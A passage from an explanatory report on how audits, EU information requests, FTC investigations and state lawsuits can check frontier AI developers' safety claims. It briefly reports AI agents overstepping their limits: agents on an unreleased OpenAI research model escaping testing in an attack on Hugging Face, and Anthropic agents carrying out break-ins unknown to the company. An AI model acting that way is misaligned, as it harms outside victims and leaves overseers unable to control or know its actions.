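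METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In May it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But METR has not yet told a company that hosts its staff that a model is too dangerous to use or release.

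## Laws and investigations that can compel a check

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to it. Some governments can now order a check without a company's agreement. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The European Commission can demand evidence to check whether a company is obeying EU law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can investigate when they suspect that a company has harmed or deceived consumers.

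### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the bill as bipartisan. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and safety framework duties begin a year later.

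The audit duty applies to the same large developers as California's SB 53. Today, only a handful of models exceed both laws' threshold of 10^26 computing operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of audits should grow more slowly, because each company needs only one audit a year, however many models it has.

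The auditor checks the company's compliance with section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section largely repeats SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose information but doesn't judge which models are good or bad.

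The auditor therefore doesn't have to test the model, but the audit still covers the developer's own test results. The auditor can compare the company's published summary of its risk assessments with the full records. If a developer ran a dangerous-capability test five times and published only the most reassuring score, an auditor who saw all five could call the summary misleading. An auditor would be less likely to catch a test with a faulty answer key, because the company could still report its results accurately.

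In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project had to rely on OpenAI's published documents to argue that the company had skipped a safeguard required by its own framework. An Illinois auditor could also have read the internal records, and would have had to describe any material deviation from the framework and the company's reasons for it. But the audit is annual, so the findings might have come many months after the release.

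Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to question staff or run the models. That could be a serious gap, since METR got Anthropic to correct its claim about chain-of-thought training by asking follow-up questions.

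Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that hires such people could qualify. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

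The auditor's report must include its methods, any conflicts of interest and a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the state's Attorney General is also redacted. METR can publicly object to a redaction that Anthropic makes, but the Act gives auditors no such right.

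Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California's governor signed two related laws on September 9, 2026, neither of which requires audits of developers. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organizations. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how assessors apply, what expertise they need and when it can withdraw their approval. The agency must also convene working groups of safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others to work on standards.

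The law states that developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the signed version includes neither.

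Companies may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The audit could therefore help the company defend itself or help the plaintiff, depending on what it found.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, they must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't examine their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the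 audit. The signed law bars auditors from taking a job with the company while the audit is under way. Earlier versions would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards.

The most useful rule for readers requires the auditor's report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence. However, the auditor must give the report to the company but doesn't have to make it public. Joining the register also proves little about an auditor's quality, because auditors describe their own methods and credentials and the state doesn't endorse them.

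### When EU rules call for an outside evaluator

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

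Article 55 doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. That expectation comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exemptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, such as one that has already gone through a full risk assessment.
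- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions are sensible, but a developer could overuse them. The developer makes the safety comparison itself, so an error in its own tests could also exempt it from the outside test that would have caught the error. Evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered little time or poor terms.

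Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, has said that the Act itself requires outside testing of very capable models. A company that had not signed the Code could dispute that requirement, but it would still have to show that its own evaluation was good enough.

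### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, which also lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

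A company can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or having inadequate safeguards. The maximum fine in each case is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. In a separate set of requests, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market.

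In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins. Virkkunen's later account suggests that the first questions were more general. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had answered them and that the AI Office sent both specific questions about the incidents on November 6. The office asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible.

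Both companies had already reported incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen said these reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, as Anthropic had not known about its four break-ins. A legal demand can force a company to hand over what it knows, but it works less well if nobody at the company has read the records.

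The Commission may also have trouble applying the Act to models that companies use only in-house. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to the agent incidents. Some argue that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

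This matters because most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The Commission has a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than over the research model, which did most of the damage. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the least power over the models that outsiders already know least about. Illinois avoids part of this problem by requiring developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

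### How a safety claim can be deceptive

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The FTC has no law specifically on AI safety tests, but it can act against any business that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly.

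Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests support the claim, it must have those tests.

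OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra shows how this could apply, although the FTC has not said it is examining the announcement. The claim that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model is vague enough for the company to defend as an opinion. The 0% result in the scope test is a factual claim, so the FTC could ask for the number of runs, the safeguards in place and any results OpenAI left out.

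OpenAI disclosed Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks only in the system card, not in the announcement. Disclosing them the same day helps its defence, but the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and in the FTC's view small print doesn't always correct a misleading headline. OpenAI could also argue that the institute tested Astra without the safeguards in the public product, so customers were not misled about what they were buying. The case would depend on evidence that only OpenAI and a few testers have.

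A company can also break the law without saying anything false if it engages in an unfair practice, meaning one that causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a hacking test cause harm.

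### The demands of mid-October

Two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies. The FTC can use these materials to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. It also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath.

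CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the FTC would later send demands to third-party organisations. METR would be an obvious recipient because it interviewed OpenAI researchers about the Hugging Face attack and gave the company a private report with more evidence than its public report. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not normally excuse METR from answering a legal demand.

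The FTC could use METR's evidence to test OpenAI's answers. But a demand for it could make METR's work harder, because a developer's staff may speak less freely to an evaluator if a regulator could obtain what they say.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can negotiate an order that requires regular outside assessments. It did this with Facebook in 2012, after accusing the company of deceiving users about privacy. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and found them effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that included breaking the order.

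### The suit by eight states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October. Engadget reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws, and The News International reports that the suit concerns young people's safety and the mental health risks of ChatGPT. Its subject is therefore closer to the problems users found in GPT-4o than to the Hugging Face attack.

The case could still reveal how OpenAI tests its products. If it goes ahead, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They could ask whether OpenAI tested for a particular harm, what the results were and who decided to launch anyway. OpenAI volunteered some of those answers about the April 2025 update, but in court it could not choose which questions to answer. A settlement could end the case before any of this became public.

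### The White House Accord and pending laws

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own.

| Mechanism | What starts the check | Who can see non-public evidence | Penalty |
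|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The calendar, every year from 2028 | An auditor chosen by the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU request for information | The Commission's decision to ask | The Commission and any experts it appoints | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| FTC investigation | Suspected harm or deception | The FTC | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it |
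| Suit by the states | Alleged breach of consumer law | The states and the court | Depends on each state's law |
| White House Accord | The companies' own promise | An auditor, if the company hires one | None |

The accord could still create legal risk. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception even when no law required the company to make them. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC could act on that claim. A company that made no such claim would not face this risk.

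It is uncertain how readily the FTC would do so. Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. But the FTC sent its demands two weeks after the signing, so the accord did not stop its inquiry.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as California does. Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it imposes no duties.

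If the federal government adopts its own rule, Illinois's emergency management agency can let a developer follow that rule instead of the state's, but only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could still override the state laws with a weaker requirement.

### Do audits mean anything without a standard?

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors. She warned that a register of auditors would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition answered that businesses could not operate without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could build the same confidence in AI.

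His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which supports Bennett's point. The Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but those don't specify how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Facebook's case shows that a respected firm can report that controls are effective while missing a serious failure.

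However, an auditor can check some things without an agreed test of AI safety, such as whether the company ran the evaluations it promised, whether the published scores match the records, and whether anyone overrode a safeguard. The auditor can judge these against the developer's own documents. For example, an auditor reading OpenAI's records would not have needed a technical benchmark to find that staff had let a test continue after the security alert of June 27.

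Such an audit can find more when the promises are specific. If one developer promises to pause internal use of a model that scores above 50% on a named test, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can easily tell whether the first kept its promise but will struggle to find the second in breach. The second could get a cleaner report while doing less for safety, so a fair comparison has to include the frameworks as well as the auditors' verdicts.

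The history of financial auditing also suggests that standards can develop after the law requires audits. US securities laws required independent audits of many companies from the early 1930s, before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars of inventory, which its auditors had never physically checked. The profession then made inspecting inventory a normal part of an audit. Early AI audits will probably miss things too, and publishing their methods, as Illinois requires, should make the mistakes easier to learn from.

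Bennett is right that the first audits can certify that a developer followed its own rules and reported its results accurately, but not that the model is safe. Waiting for a complete standard would leave even the developer's compliance with its own rules and the accuracy of its reports unchecked.

### Does liability discourage candour?

Developers might also disclose less if regulators use their disclosures against them. Anthropic found and published its first three break-ins although no victim had contacted it, and two and a half months later the FTC sent it a demand. Virkkunen has said that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market.

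A company deciding whether to disclose a problem has to weigh the cost of admitting it against the chance that someone else will reveal it. Suppose disclosure costs the company $10 million, and concealment costs it $50 million if someone else reveals the problem. Disclosure is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 20%, since 20% of $50 million is $10 million. Many victims of attacks by AI agents so far did not notice them, so a company might judge the chance to be much lower.

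Raising the penalty by $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, would lower that threshold only from 20% to 19.6%. In this example, an auditor who raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 30% would encourage candour far more, because that increase would change the company's decision.

Lawmakers can also make honest disclosure less risky for companies. Illinois has the same good-faith exemption as California, which should protect a company that, like Anthropic, published an early explanation of its break-ins and later withdrew part of it. Illinois also exempts incident reports from public records requests. US aviation goes further by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

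Laws can also require developers to report safety incidents, so that developers take a legal risk by staying silent. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but it defines such incidents almost as narrowly as California does. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins might not have qualified, because nobody reported an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. If so, developers could still have chosen whether to tell the public.

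There is little evidence yet of how developers respond to this pressure. The FTC's inquiry did not stop Anthropic from publishing its report on Claude's misuse of outside websites on October 9, nine days after the agency confirmed the inquiry. An accurate admission is not itself deceptive, though it may expose an earlier claim that was. Developers would have a reason to correct their mistakes if the law protected such admissions while still allowing action over earlier claims that misled customers.
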